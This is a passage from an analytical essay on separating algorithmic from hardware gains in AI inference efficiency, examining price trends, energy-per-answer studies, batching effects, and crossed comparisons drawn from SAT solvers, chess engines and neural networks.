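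This is partly reasonable, since someone who wants to know the lowest price for a given score should look only at the cheapest models. But it doesn't explain why models built for other purposes would become relatively worse value over time. If the number of poor-value models were the same every year, the trend would not change. In the LessWrong version, Gundlach and colleagues wrote of a similar gap that "we do not quite know why this is the case".

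Longer answers may be one cause of the difference between the two sets of regressions. The same-day regressions, which gave a rate of three- to fourfold a year, covered a wide range of open models but used the price per token. The later regressions use the price of running the whole test. If many newer open models reason at length, the price per token could have fallen without the price per answer falling. This is only a possibility, because the two versions also use different tests and dates.

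Selection can also produce a price decline where none exists, because the frontier sample keeps a model only if no earlier one was both better and cheaper. Suppose five equally good models appear one after another, priced at $4, $2, $6, $1 and $5. The prices have no clear trend, but the filter keeps only the models at $4, $2 and $1. The first model is kept at any price because it has no predecessors, while each later one is compared with more models. Real inference costs have certainly fallen, so selection doesn't explain all of the threefold rate, but it probably exaggerates the rate by an unknown amount.

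The filter also favours models that do unusually well on the test used. Epoch AI warns that developers sometimes train on test questions or use knowledge of a test to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. A small model with an inflated score would enter the frontier as a cheap way to reach high performance.

The 3.22 is therefore best understood as the rate at which the cheapest open model for a given science score improved over 19 months. It is probably too high as an estimate of how fast the computation needed by models in general is falling. Its interval doesn't reflect this because it takes the choice of sample as given.

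### Why the best models cost more to run

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because new records took larger models and longer reasoning. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices fall tenfold over a period when a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference. Matching the old record would then cost a tenth as much as before, but setting the new one would cost ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model took ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

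Users therefore pay for part of the improvement in scores. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by predicting each frontier model's score first from its date alone, then from its date and the cost of the test. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year under the date-only trend, but to about 66% with cost held fixed.

Higher spending mattered less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified than on GPQA Diamond. Record scores rose 14% faster than the trend for frontier models at a fixed cost on AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48% faster on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. This training can raise a model's score without directly raising the cost of running it.

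## What do measurements of energy per answer show?

Energy per answer can be measured with a power meter and, unlike price, does not include a profit margin. It also avoids most of the faults of operations per watt. It includes the energy a chip uses while waiting for memory, it rises when a model writes more tokens, and it does not require anyone to decide what counts as an operation.

Energy per answer also reflects savings from choosing which model handles each query, without improving the models or chips. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Software sent the easier queries to small models on a desktop computer and the rest to a large model in a data centre. This used 64% less energy than sending every query to the large model, even when the software chose correctly only 80% of the time.

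A figure in joules still depends on what the measurement includes, the batch size, the length of the answers and how good they have to be. *Intelligence per Watt* is a useful example because it attributes part of an improvement to models and part to chips, and those shares change completely depending on the unit.

### Fivefold or eighteenfold?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters, small enough to run outside a data centre. They used eight kinds of chip and a million real chat and reasoning queries. Another language model judged whether each chat answer was at least as good as one from the much larger Qwen3 235B, while reasoning answers had to match a reference. In the main experiments, each chip handled one query at a time.

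The study's main measure is accuracy per watt, the share of queries a model answers correctly divided by the chip's average power. The table shows the study's representative model and chip for each year. The last row isn't in the study and was calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B | – |
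| Chip | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max | – |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% | 3.1× higher |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 | 5.3× higher |
| Implied average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W | 1.7× lower |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the 3.1 to models and the 1.7 to hardware. Measured in doublings, models supplied about two thirds of the improvement.

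They also calculated accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold. Models again contributed a 3.1-fold gain, but hardware contributed 5.9-fold, or about 60% of the doublings. Algorithms therefore appear to matter more than chips when efficiency is measured per watt, but less when it is measured per joule.

The two results also cover different periods. The per-watt gain took two years and the per-joule gain took 16 months, so they may have different starting points too. Over 16 months, the 3.1-fold model gain equals about 2.3-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. That is closer to the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices, but still below it.

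### Watts leave out time

Unlike operations per watt, accuracy per watt has no hidden "per second", so it isn't the same as accuracy per joule. The two measures are related by

accuracy per joule = accuracy per watt ÷ seconds per answer

The 1.7-fold hardware gain is therefore only a fall in power draw, from 293 to 171 watts. By this measure, a chip that used half the power but took ten times as long would count as a twofold improvement, although each answer would take five times as much energy.

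A similar pattern appears in the study's own data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 command-line tasks, once using a server with eight H100s and once using an M4 Max.

| | Eight H100s | One M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Average power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per task | 2.0 s | 22.3 s |
| Energy per task | 2,300 J | 6,580 J |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00035 | 0.00127 |
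| Correct answers per million joules | 173 | 57 |

The M4 Max scores 3.7 times as high per watt, but it uses almost three times as much energy for each task. Running the same 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, an iPhone scored about seven times as high as the M4 Max per watt but only twice as high per joule, because it took 37 seconds per answer and the M4 Max took 3.5.

The per-joule result is better than the per-watt result for almost any purpose. Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend the per-watt measure for devices that can't get rid of much heat, and the per-joule measure for energy budgets. But a heat limit only determines which chips are allowed. A device limited to 10 watts can use 36,000 joules each hour, and how many questions it can answer correctly in that time depends on its accuracy per joule.

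### Is the M4 Max's power figure right?

The 1.7-fold gain also depends on which model the M4 Max was running. Dividing published accuracy by published accuracy per watt implies an average power of about 353 watts for each of four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) on that chip, but 171 watts for GPT-OSS-120B. If the 2025 column used 353 watts, the hardware factor would be 293 ÷ 353, or 0.83, and chips would seem to have become less efficient.

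Some difference is to be expected, because a model that spends more time waiting for memory can draw less power. In that case, part of the "hardware" gain comes from the model. But 353 watts also looks too high. Apple sells the M4 Max in a laptop that comes with a 140-watt charger, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues say their readings cover only the graphics part of the chip. They warn that software power readings can be wrong by 10% to 15%, far too little to explain a twofold difference.

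The per-joule results for Apple's chips depend on the same power readings, because the study calculates energy by adding up power over time. If the M4 Max is the endpoint of the 5.9-fold hardware gain, that figure could be wrong by a similar factor.

### A 2018 chip in the 2023 column

The dates in the table clearly show the date confound. NVIDIA announced the Quadro RTX 6000 in August 2018, and its datasheet is from 2019. The RTX 6000 Ada, which represents 2024, went on sale in December 2022, so even in 2023 the Quadro was not the best workstation card available. Apple announced the M4 Max in October 2024, about six years after the Quadro.

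The next table shows the yearly hardware improvement calculated from both sets of dates. Its last column is based on the assumption that the per-joule result compares the same two chips.

| Dates used | Years apart | Yearly gain per watt (1.7× in total) | Yearly gain per joule (5.9× in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's labels, 2023 and 2025 | 2 | 31% | 143% |
| The chips' announcements | 6.2 | 9% | 33% |

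If the hardware gain had taken place over the 16 months given for the per-joule result, hardware would have improved 3.8-fold a year. Dating the chips by their announcements reduces this to 33% a year, which is within the published range of 26% to 40% for peak operations per watt. The agreement may be a coincidence, given the doubts about the power readings, but it suggests that chip efficiency did not improve unusually fast between 2023 and 2025.

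The manufacturing process also changed. The Quadro is a 12-nanometre chip, the RTX 6000 Ada belongs to the 5-nanometre generation and the M4 Max to the 3-nanometre one. A better process lets a chipmaker do the same work with less power or more work with the same power. The fall in watts is therefore an incomplete measure of even the process gain, because it leaves out any part the designers used to do more work.

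Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the per-joule gain to fast stacked memory and dedicated matrix units in newer chips. That explanation fits data-centre chips better than the M4 Max, which reads 546 billion bytes per second from memory, compared with 672 billion for the older Quadro. A chip handling one query at a time spends most of its time reading parameters, so the M4 Max should be slightly slower than the Quadro if both hold the whole model in memory.

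A more likely explanation is that the Quadro couldn't comfortably hold Mixtral. The model has about 47 billion parameters, which take up 93 gigabytes at 16 bits and 23 gigabytes at 4 bits. The Quadro has 24 gigabytes of memory, while the M4 Max in the study has 128. A chip without enough memory has to fetch parameters from elsewhere in the computer, which is much slower. Extra memory is a hardware improvement, but its benefit appears suddenly when a model fits and is a poor measure of the energy used per operation.

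The choice of model for 2023 may also exaggerate the algorithmic gain. The study's table lists "Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1", which is the base version, and its developer hadn't trained it to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B both had that training. If the study used the base version, the 23.2% understates what people could get from a local model at the end of 2023.

Since the model and the chip both change in every column, the table can't show how Mixtral would have done on the M4 Max. GPT-OSS-120B couldn't have run on the Quadro alone, because its parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. The study also runs identical recent models on several chips. A B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max, but this is a difference between two kinds of chip and doesn't show how chips improved over time.

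Chung and colleagues' comparison of the B200 and the H100 is a cleaner measure of progress over time, because both chips ran the same models. The B200's median energy saving was 35% per token, which is a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, or about 24% a year if the chips are two years apart.

### How good do the answers have to be?

*Intelligence per Watt* divides a score by power or energy and lets the score rise, whereas studies of algorithmic efficiency usually hold it fixed. In the per-watt result, the 3.1-fold gain from models comes entirely from higher accuracy.

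This becomes a problem as scores approach 100%. Accuracy can rise from 71.3% by at most a factor of 1.4, so the measured contribution of algorithms has to shrink unless someone introduces harder questions. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the mistakes but counts as only a 10% gain.

The size of the model gain also depends heavily on the questions. Between April 2024 and August 2025, the share of chat queries on which the best local models matched or beat Qwen3 235B rose 2.8-fold, from 28.0% to 78.2%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose 1.7-fold, from 48.7% to 80.9%. If only the reasoning questions were counted, the gains from models and hardware would be roughly equal even in the per-watt comparison. The study's main text gives improvements from 2023 to 2025 of only 32% for chat and 50% for reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. The chat score also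 depends on the comparison model, since a weaker model than Qwen3 235B would have raised the early scores more than the late ones.

Accuracy per joule has a simple meaning, the number of correct answers a user gets for each joule. But it can favour a model that fails at nearly everything. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran three models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools such as web search. All three used a server with eight H100s.

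| Model | Tasks solved | Energy per attempt | Energy per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.4% | 7,310 J | 45,000 J |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.5% | 1,180 J | 21,000 J |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6% | 1,000 J | 12,000 J |

Qwen3 235B used less than half as much energy per solved task as MiniMax-M2.5, but it solved nine tasks while MiniMax-M2.5 solved 27. Its efficiency doesn't help a user who needs the tasks it didn't solve. The samples are also small, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this experiment as a sanity check.

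Reducing numerical precision raises the same problem. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut the energy use of Qwen3 14B by a factor of about 3.2, but its score on a test of graduate-level questions fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. Accuracy per joule still rose 2.9-fold. Someone who needs a score of at least 54% cannot use the 4-bit version and would have to find out how much energy a larger 4-bit model uses.

### Sixty-four queries at once

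A personal computer usually serves one person, so testing it with one query at a time is realistic, but a data-centre chip usually handles a batch of queries from many people. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the difference batching makes on a B200. The figures below are correct answers per million joules.

| Model | One query at a time | 64 at a time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 1,049 | 11.8× |
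| Qwen3 14B | 72 | 806 | 11.2× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 | 1,322 | 19.7× |

For Qwen3 8B, energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules with no change to the model or the chip. This roughly 12-fold reduction is about twice the 5.9-fold hardware gain in accuracy per joule that the study reports.

Batch size also changes which model ranks as most efficient. Of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B gives the fewest correct answers per joule when the chip handles one query at a time and the most when it handles 64 at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that the relative rankings of models and chips stay stable as the batch grows, but the ranking of these three models changes.

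Accuracy per watt gives an even odder result. It fell by a factor of 3.5 with the larger batch because the B200's power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts. Larger batches therefore look much less efficient by this measure, although they are one of the most effective ways to save energy in a data centre.

The energy saving comes with slower answers. If all 64 queries start and finish together, they use 64 × 548 joules, so at 883 watts they take about 40 seconds, compared with about 25 seconds for a single query.

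Batching changes the comparison between personal computers and data centres most. With one query at a time, the B200 gives 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max for Qwen3 8B and 1.6 times as many for GPT-OSS-120B. With 64 queries at a time on the B200, it gives about 28 and 31 times as many, respectively. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison understates the efficiency of data-centre chips. Their simulation of a day's queries assumed batches of 16 for the large model. A larger batch would have reduced that model's energy use per query and made the 64% saving smaller.

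Neither lead includes the energy used by equipment around the chip. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, so a figure for the chips alone should be multiplied by roughly 2.5 to cover the whole data centre. That would raise Qwen3 8B's 548 joules to about 1,400, or 0.38 watt-hours. A desktop computer also uses power outside its graphics chip, but it doesn't need a cooling plant.

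### Google's 33-fold reduction

The largest published fall in energy per answer comes from Google. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in one year, to 0.24 watt-hours. Carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, because emissions per watt-hour also fell, by a factor of about 1.3. The paper's abstract attributes the lower emissions to Google's purchases of clean energy as well as its software.

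This measurement covers a real service and has a wide boundary, so it is more informative than most laboratory figures. But the prompts and models weren't held fixed between the two periods, so it doesn't show an efficiency gain at fixed performance. If Google moved most prompts from a large model to a small one, the energy per prompt would fall even if the small model gave worse answers. The abstract attributes the reduction to "software efficiency efforts" and doesn't mention newer chips, although a chip upgrade during the year would also have lowered the figure.

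A median can also change much more than the total. A 33-fold reduction to 0.24 watt-hours implies a starting figure of about 7.9. Suppose that 55% of prompts at first went to a model using 7.9 watt-hours each and 45% to one using 0.24, and that a year later the shares had swapped. The median would fall 33-fold, but the average would fall only from 4.5 to 3.7 watt-hours, or by 17%. Nothing suggests this happened at Google. But multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total energy use, because a few long documents or long chains of reasoning can raise the total a lot without affecting the median.

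The starting figure is surprisingly high, about 26 times Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, a leading model of the same period. Epoch AI's boundary leaves out idle machines, but in Google's latest figures the wide boundary gives a result only 2.4 times as high as the narrow one. Gemini was probably running inefficiently at the start of the year, perhaps because it used a large model or had many machines waiting for users. If so, some of the 33-fold reduction was a one-time correction that Google can't repeat.

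The wide boundary includes the energy used by idle machines and divides it among all the prompts. If a service receives twice as many prompts without adding machines, the idle energy per prompt falls by more than half, because the machines spend less time idle and the remaining idle energy is divided among twice as many prompts. A growing service can therefore report lower energy per answer without changing its models or chips.

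Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have Google's machines or its users' prompts. Chung and colleagues call its scope the most comprehensive of the disclosures they discuss, but say that measuring internal systems limits how far the result applies elsewhere. The 0.24 watt-hour figure is good evidence that a large company can serve ordinary chat prompts using little energy, but the 33-fold fall is weak evidence about the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. It would be a mistake to divide that fall by an estimate of hardware gains and attribute the rest to algorithms.

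### Measurements from 2026

Public benchmarks let outsiders check the results, but each has limitations. The AI Energy Score from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs one query at a time. Chung and colleagues argue that this leaves the chip underused and that the figures therefore don't represent real services. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, counts a result only if the system reaches a set accuracy. This avoids rewarding bad answers, but the benchmark covers only a few models and tasks.

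Chung and colleagues build on the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which covers many more models under realistic conditions, and trace each difference in energy to a cause. A model may use more energy because it does more computation, because its size leaves too little memory for a large batch, or because the server's CPU prepares work too slowly and leaves the GPU idle. The distinction matters for dividing gains between algorithms and hardware. A better model reduces the computation, extra memory allows a larger batch, and a faster CPU or better serving software keeps the GPU busy. All three lower the energy per answer, but only the first would appear in a count of operations.

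*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026) argues that none of these benchmarks measures both capability and energy for a broad set of models on busy servers. Its experiments use scored test questions as the workload and keep the server full by adding new requests as old ones finish. They compare the same systems with reasoning on or off and with different answer-length limits, number formats and chips. If a model writes 10,000 tokens to gain a few points, this design measures the energy used to gain them.

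But a full server is a best case. Real services have quiet hours and keep spare machines for busy ones, so their energy per answer will be higher than the benchmark's. *TokWatt* (2026), an open database, addresses the boundary problem by labelling energy figures for AI agents and chat answers with what they include. These labels can stop a reader from comparing a chip's energy use with a whole building's, but the batch size or answer length will still be missing if the original source left it out.

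## What would separate the two gains properly?

A crossed comparison runs the old and the new method on both the old and the new chip, which gives four results. Most published splits have only two of these, the old method on the old chip and the new method on the new chip. Those two give the total gain but don't show how much came from the method and how much from the chip. The split in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al.) also lacks the other two results. Price studies use a hardware deflator taken from other data in their place.

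### An example with four results

Suppose that producing an answer of fixed quality takes the following amounts of energy.

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 J | 40 J |
| New method | 20 J | 4 J |

The total gain is 25×, and there are two correct ways to divide it between the algorithm and the chip, depending on which changes first. Changing the algorithm first gives a 5× gain, and the new chip then gives another 5×. Changing the chip first gives a 2.5× gain, and the new algorithm then gives another 10×.

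If the two gains were independent, the new method on the new chip would use 100 ÷ (5 × 2.5), or 8 joules. It uses 4, so the combination saves an extra factor of 2:

joint factor = (40 × 20) ÷ (100 × 4) = 2

A joint factor of 1 means the gains are independent, and a factor below 1 means they overlap. Algorithmic gains can also overlap with one another, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several improvements to language-model training.

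The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits a joint gain among its ingredients by averaging what each one adds over every possible order. Because efficiency gains multiply, the average should be on a log scale. The algorithm then gets √(5 × 10), or 7.1×, and the chip gets √(2.5 × 5), or 3.5×. The two factors multiply to 25, and the algorithm accounts for 61% of the doublings.

No user would see either of these averages. The new method saves a factor of 5 on an old chip and a factor of 10 on a new one. The averages also hide the joint gain. A method that saved 7.1× on any chip and a chip that saved 3.5× with any method would produce the same split with no joint gain.

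### Old and new logic solvers

One of the few complete crossed tests comes from outside neural networks. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether any choice of true and false values can make a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems at least one solver in each group solved.

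| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (Grasp, zChaff, siege) | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL, MapleSat19) | 124 | 198 |

New solvers alone add 37 problems, and so does a new computer alone. Together they add 111, so a third of the improvement requires both. For the average solver, about half of the improvement requires both. The old solvers' average rises from 26.3% to 40.0% on the new computer, while the new solvers' average rises from 46.8% to 95.5%.

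Fichte and colleagues compare the two mixed results, old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old one, and conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. This is a sound way to find out which contribution is larger, because the Shapley value gives algorithms and hardware half of the joint gain each, and the halves cancel in the comparison. But it doesn't show how large the joint gain is.

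The result also depends on the choice of solver for each era. MapleSat19 solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the 1999 one. Glucose solved 188 and 106. The three new solvers ranked in opposite order on the two machines. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that tuning for modern hardware is one cause. Among the old solvers, siege solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp improved only from 73 to 76.

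Two features of the test probably make the joint gain look smaller than it is. The new solvers on the new computer solved almost all the test problems, leaving little room to show a larger gain, and every solver could use only 512 megabytes of memory, even on a server with 128 gigabytes.

### When a program won't run on the old machine

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues attempted a similar comparison for linear programs, which find the best plan under linear constraints. They estimate that hardware became about 20 times as fast and algorithms about 9 times. For the harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, they put the algorithmic gain at about 50-fold.

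One of the four results is missing because the new solvers won't run on the 32-bit computers of 2001. (Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly say in their summary of the study that they did.) Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain with old solvers and the algorithmic gain on a new computer. This amounts to upgrading the hardware first and the solvers second, which credits any joint gain to algorithms. There probably is a joint gain, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one.

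The algorithmic factors also leave out problems that the old solvers never finished. In one standard collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the problems within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues point out that a researcher could get a speed-up of any size by adding such problems and extending the time limit.

### Chess programs on borrowed time

Chess is a convenient test case because players' ratings measure performance consistently. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a test that would separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

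He proposed two matches. One would measure pure software improvement by finding how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware. The other would measure software improvement and adaptation together by finding how much computation the old program needs to compete with the new one on modern hardware. In his illustration, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software improvement would then account for a 100-fold gain and adaptation for another 100-fold.

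*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports a version of the second match. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, which is a software gain of about five doublings. Good consumer processors became about 8 times as fast over the same period, or about three doublings.

The eightfold speed-up was worth 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent list but 631 in the developers' own matches between versions, so hardware explains 50% of the gap by the first measure and 30% by the second. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the shares might differ in longer games.

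A crossed comparison can fail because the old and new methods are too far apart in performance. The same experimenter first tried a much older program, Rebel 6, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which made its strength impossible to measure.

For the other direction, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. PC programs didn't reach that level until around 2006. This estimate uses a different Stockfish version and scale from the 32-fold result, so the two can't be combined to find Christiano's third factor.

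A less formal match put new software on a slow machine against old software on a fast one. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran that year's top-rated program on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1. Six games is a very small sample, and the article's publisher sold Komodo, but the result is hard to explain if hardware had produced all the progress.

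### The nearest tests on neural networks

No one appears to have published a test of old and new language models, matched for performance, on several generations of GPU. In the closest study, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024) measured the energy per image of 1,200 image classifiers on NVIDIA's A100 and its successor, the H100, using two kinds of software on each.

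Their results cover every combination of the software and chips compared. Switching from PyTorch, a standard programming library, to TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for optimising finished networks, cut energy use by an average factor of 3.89 on the A100 and 4.02 on the H100. The joint factor is 4.02 ÷ 3.89, or 1.03, so on average the two gains were almost independent.

The energy rankings of the networks were also nearly identical on the two chips, with a rank correlation of 0.994 under TensorRT. This is weaker evidence than it looks because energy use varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the networks, so a chip could double the advantage of some designs without changing the ranking much. The chips are also only one generation apart, and both have matrix units.

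Larger differences between chips can reverse a ranking. *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) reports how long AlexNet (2012) and MobileNet (2017) take to classify one image.

| Milliseconds per image | Jetson TX1 (small embedded computer) | Titan Xp (desktop GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.88 | 1.28 |
| MobileNet | 15.06 | 2.45 |

MobileNet was nearly twice as fast as AlexNet on the Jetson and about half as fast on the Titan. With large batches, AlexNet was faster on both. These chips differ in size more than in age, but the example shows that a new network can be faster than an older one on one machine and slower on another.

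A new chip can also fail to save energy. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) ran recent language models on three generations of NVIDIA chip (the V100, A30 and H100) to sort public comments about nuclear waste sites into 14 categories. The H100 saved energy only with DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before answering. For models that gave just the category, the older chips used less energy, probably because short answers left much of the H100 idle.

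### Shapley values without experiments

Nobody has trained AlexNet's design with the computing budget of a 2022 network, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated what would happen, using the formula they had fitted to published classifiers:

accuracy = S(effective computation) × S(effective data)

effective computation = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(training operations)

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Effective data has the same form as effective computation, with training images in place of training operations. The formula can predict the accuracy of combinations that nobody had tried, such as 2012 algorithms with a later network's computation. With three ingredients, the Shapley value averages each ingredient's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them.

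The shares vary widely depending on which networks are compared. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, 41% from AlexNet to a 2019 network called BiT-L, and 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a short summary of the work, attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to computation, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

The 45% for computation covers all growth in computation used for training, including growth that developers paid for by buying more chips, so it is not a hardware efficiency gain.

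The method also replaces measurements with assumptions. It uses the year to represent algorithm quality, so it treats two networks from the same year as equally advanced and assumes that progress has a constant pace. The formula adds the year and computation terms, so a year of progress multiplies effective computation by the same factor at every budget. That rules out the joint gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. The S-shaped curve does make the inputs interact in their effect on accuracy, but the size of that interaction comes mostly from the shape of the curve.

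Later networks usually had both larger budgets and better algorithms, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce estimates of algorithmic progress in language models by about a factor of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that very different parameter values fit their data about equally well, so they had to add assumptions about plausible values to get stable results.

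### Three hard cases

A 4-bit model running on a chip without 4-bit units must convert its parameters to a longer format before multiplying them, so it saves memory traffic but no arithmetic. When a large batch makes arithmetic the bottleneck, the model may gain almost nothing on that chip and a factor of two on a newer one with 4-bit units. With a single user, reading parameters is the bottleneck, so the model saves energy on both chips and most of the joint gain disappears. Joint gains from short numbers can still be large, and Dally's energy figures for short numbers and matrix instructions imply a joint factor of about 12.

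If a model is too large for the old chip's memory, one result will be missing, though several old chips can sometimes run the model together. At 16 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model in Zschache and Hartwig's tests needed two H100s, eight A30s, or two machines with four V100s each. When the old chips are spread across machines, their result also includes the overhead of communication between those machines. Zschache and Hartwig found that using two machines instead of one increased energy use even on H100s.

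If no practical group of old chips can hold the model, the gain from the new chip is infinite and can't be averaged. Koch and colleagues describe a similar case, a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it appeared in 2008. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, and a later one took 16.5 hours. That is a speed-up of about 200-fold, but no finite number describes the progress made in the first year. *Measuring hardware overhang* predicts that memory limits will restrict crossed tests in many areas of AI, because some tasks, such as driving a car, would be impossible on an Atari with any algorithm.

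The last case is about how researchers choose their methods. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Progress came after researchers began using GPUs, which were made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores in an experiment to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

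Some ideas lose out because they suit current hardware poorly. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that developers may neglect alternatives to Transformers, such as text diffusion, because current chips suit Transformers so well.

A crossed comparison can't correct for this selection. Researchers kept the new method because it worked on new chips, so it will tend to do relatively badly on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy which shows that some modern methods work better than others within old computing limits. He applied modern techniques to a 1989 image-recognition network and more than halved its errors without extra computation or data. But a small Transformer limited to the 1989 network's computation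 performed poorly. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Should joint gains be shared out?

One view is that a fair rule, such as the Shapley value, can divide joint gains between algorithms and hardware. The Shapley value treats the two alike, gives the same answer whatever order the improvements are counted in, and produces shares that add up to the total. It suits an analyst who needs a single rate of algorithmic gain.

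But the shares depend on how the analyst groups the ingredients. Suppose a saving requires a new model, new serving software and a new chip. The chip gets half of the doublings if the model and software count as one ingredient, and a third if they count separately.

The opposing view is that a gain requiring both the algorithm and the hardware belongs to neither. In *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion among chess programmers, one participant answers the question of which deserves the credit with "Neither! That is a synergistic effect." Christiano's third factor treats adaptation similarly. On this view, the invented example should be reported as a fivefold gain from the method alone, a 2.5-fold gain from the chip alone and a twofold joint gain (5 × 2.5 × 2).

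A separate term has its own drawbacks. Its value depends on the starting point, since someone working backwards from the new method and new chip would write the same total as 10 × 5 × ½. The number of joint terms also grows quickly with the number of ingredients, and three ingredients already produce four.

Reporting the joint gain separately is the better default, because readers can calculate the Shapley shares from the separate figures but can't recover the joint gain from the shares alone. The choice hardly matters when the joint factor is 1.03, as with TensorRT. When it is 2 or more, a two-way split leaves out the size of the joint gain, which a buyer or forecaster would want to know.

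### A yearly measurement

A laboratory could run a crossed comparison every year without inventing new methods. One workable protocol would be:

1. Keep one server from each generation of GPU, from the same maker and product class, and date each by when it became generally available.
2. Save the leading open-weight models each year. Fix two target scores, one easy and one hard, on questions that the laboratory keeps private.
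3. For each chip and year, find the lowest energy per answer that any saved model from that year or earlier can achieve at the target score. Include different number formats in the search. Choosing the best model separately for each chip avoids the MapleSat19 problem, in which the winner on the new machine does badly on the old one.
4. Run the models with current serving software, then repeat the tests with the original software where it still works. Report the difference as a separate gain. Fichte and colleagues recommend saving source code or self-contained programs, because old software often depends on other programs that have disappeared.
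5. Measure the power of the whole server as well as the chips, count every token, and try a range of batch sizes within a fixed limit on response time. Calculating energy from specifications isn't good enough. Yang and colleagues found that doing so underestimated energy use about threefold on average and nearly 40-fold in the worst cases.
6. Compare neighbouring years and multiply the yearly gains, so that the old and new methods are never too far apart to test. Every few years, make one longer comparison as a check.
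7. Publish all four results for every comparison, along with the joint factor. Where a model won't run, say so and give the reason.

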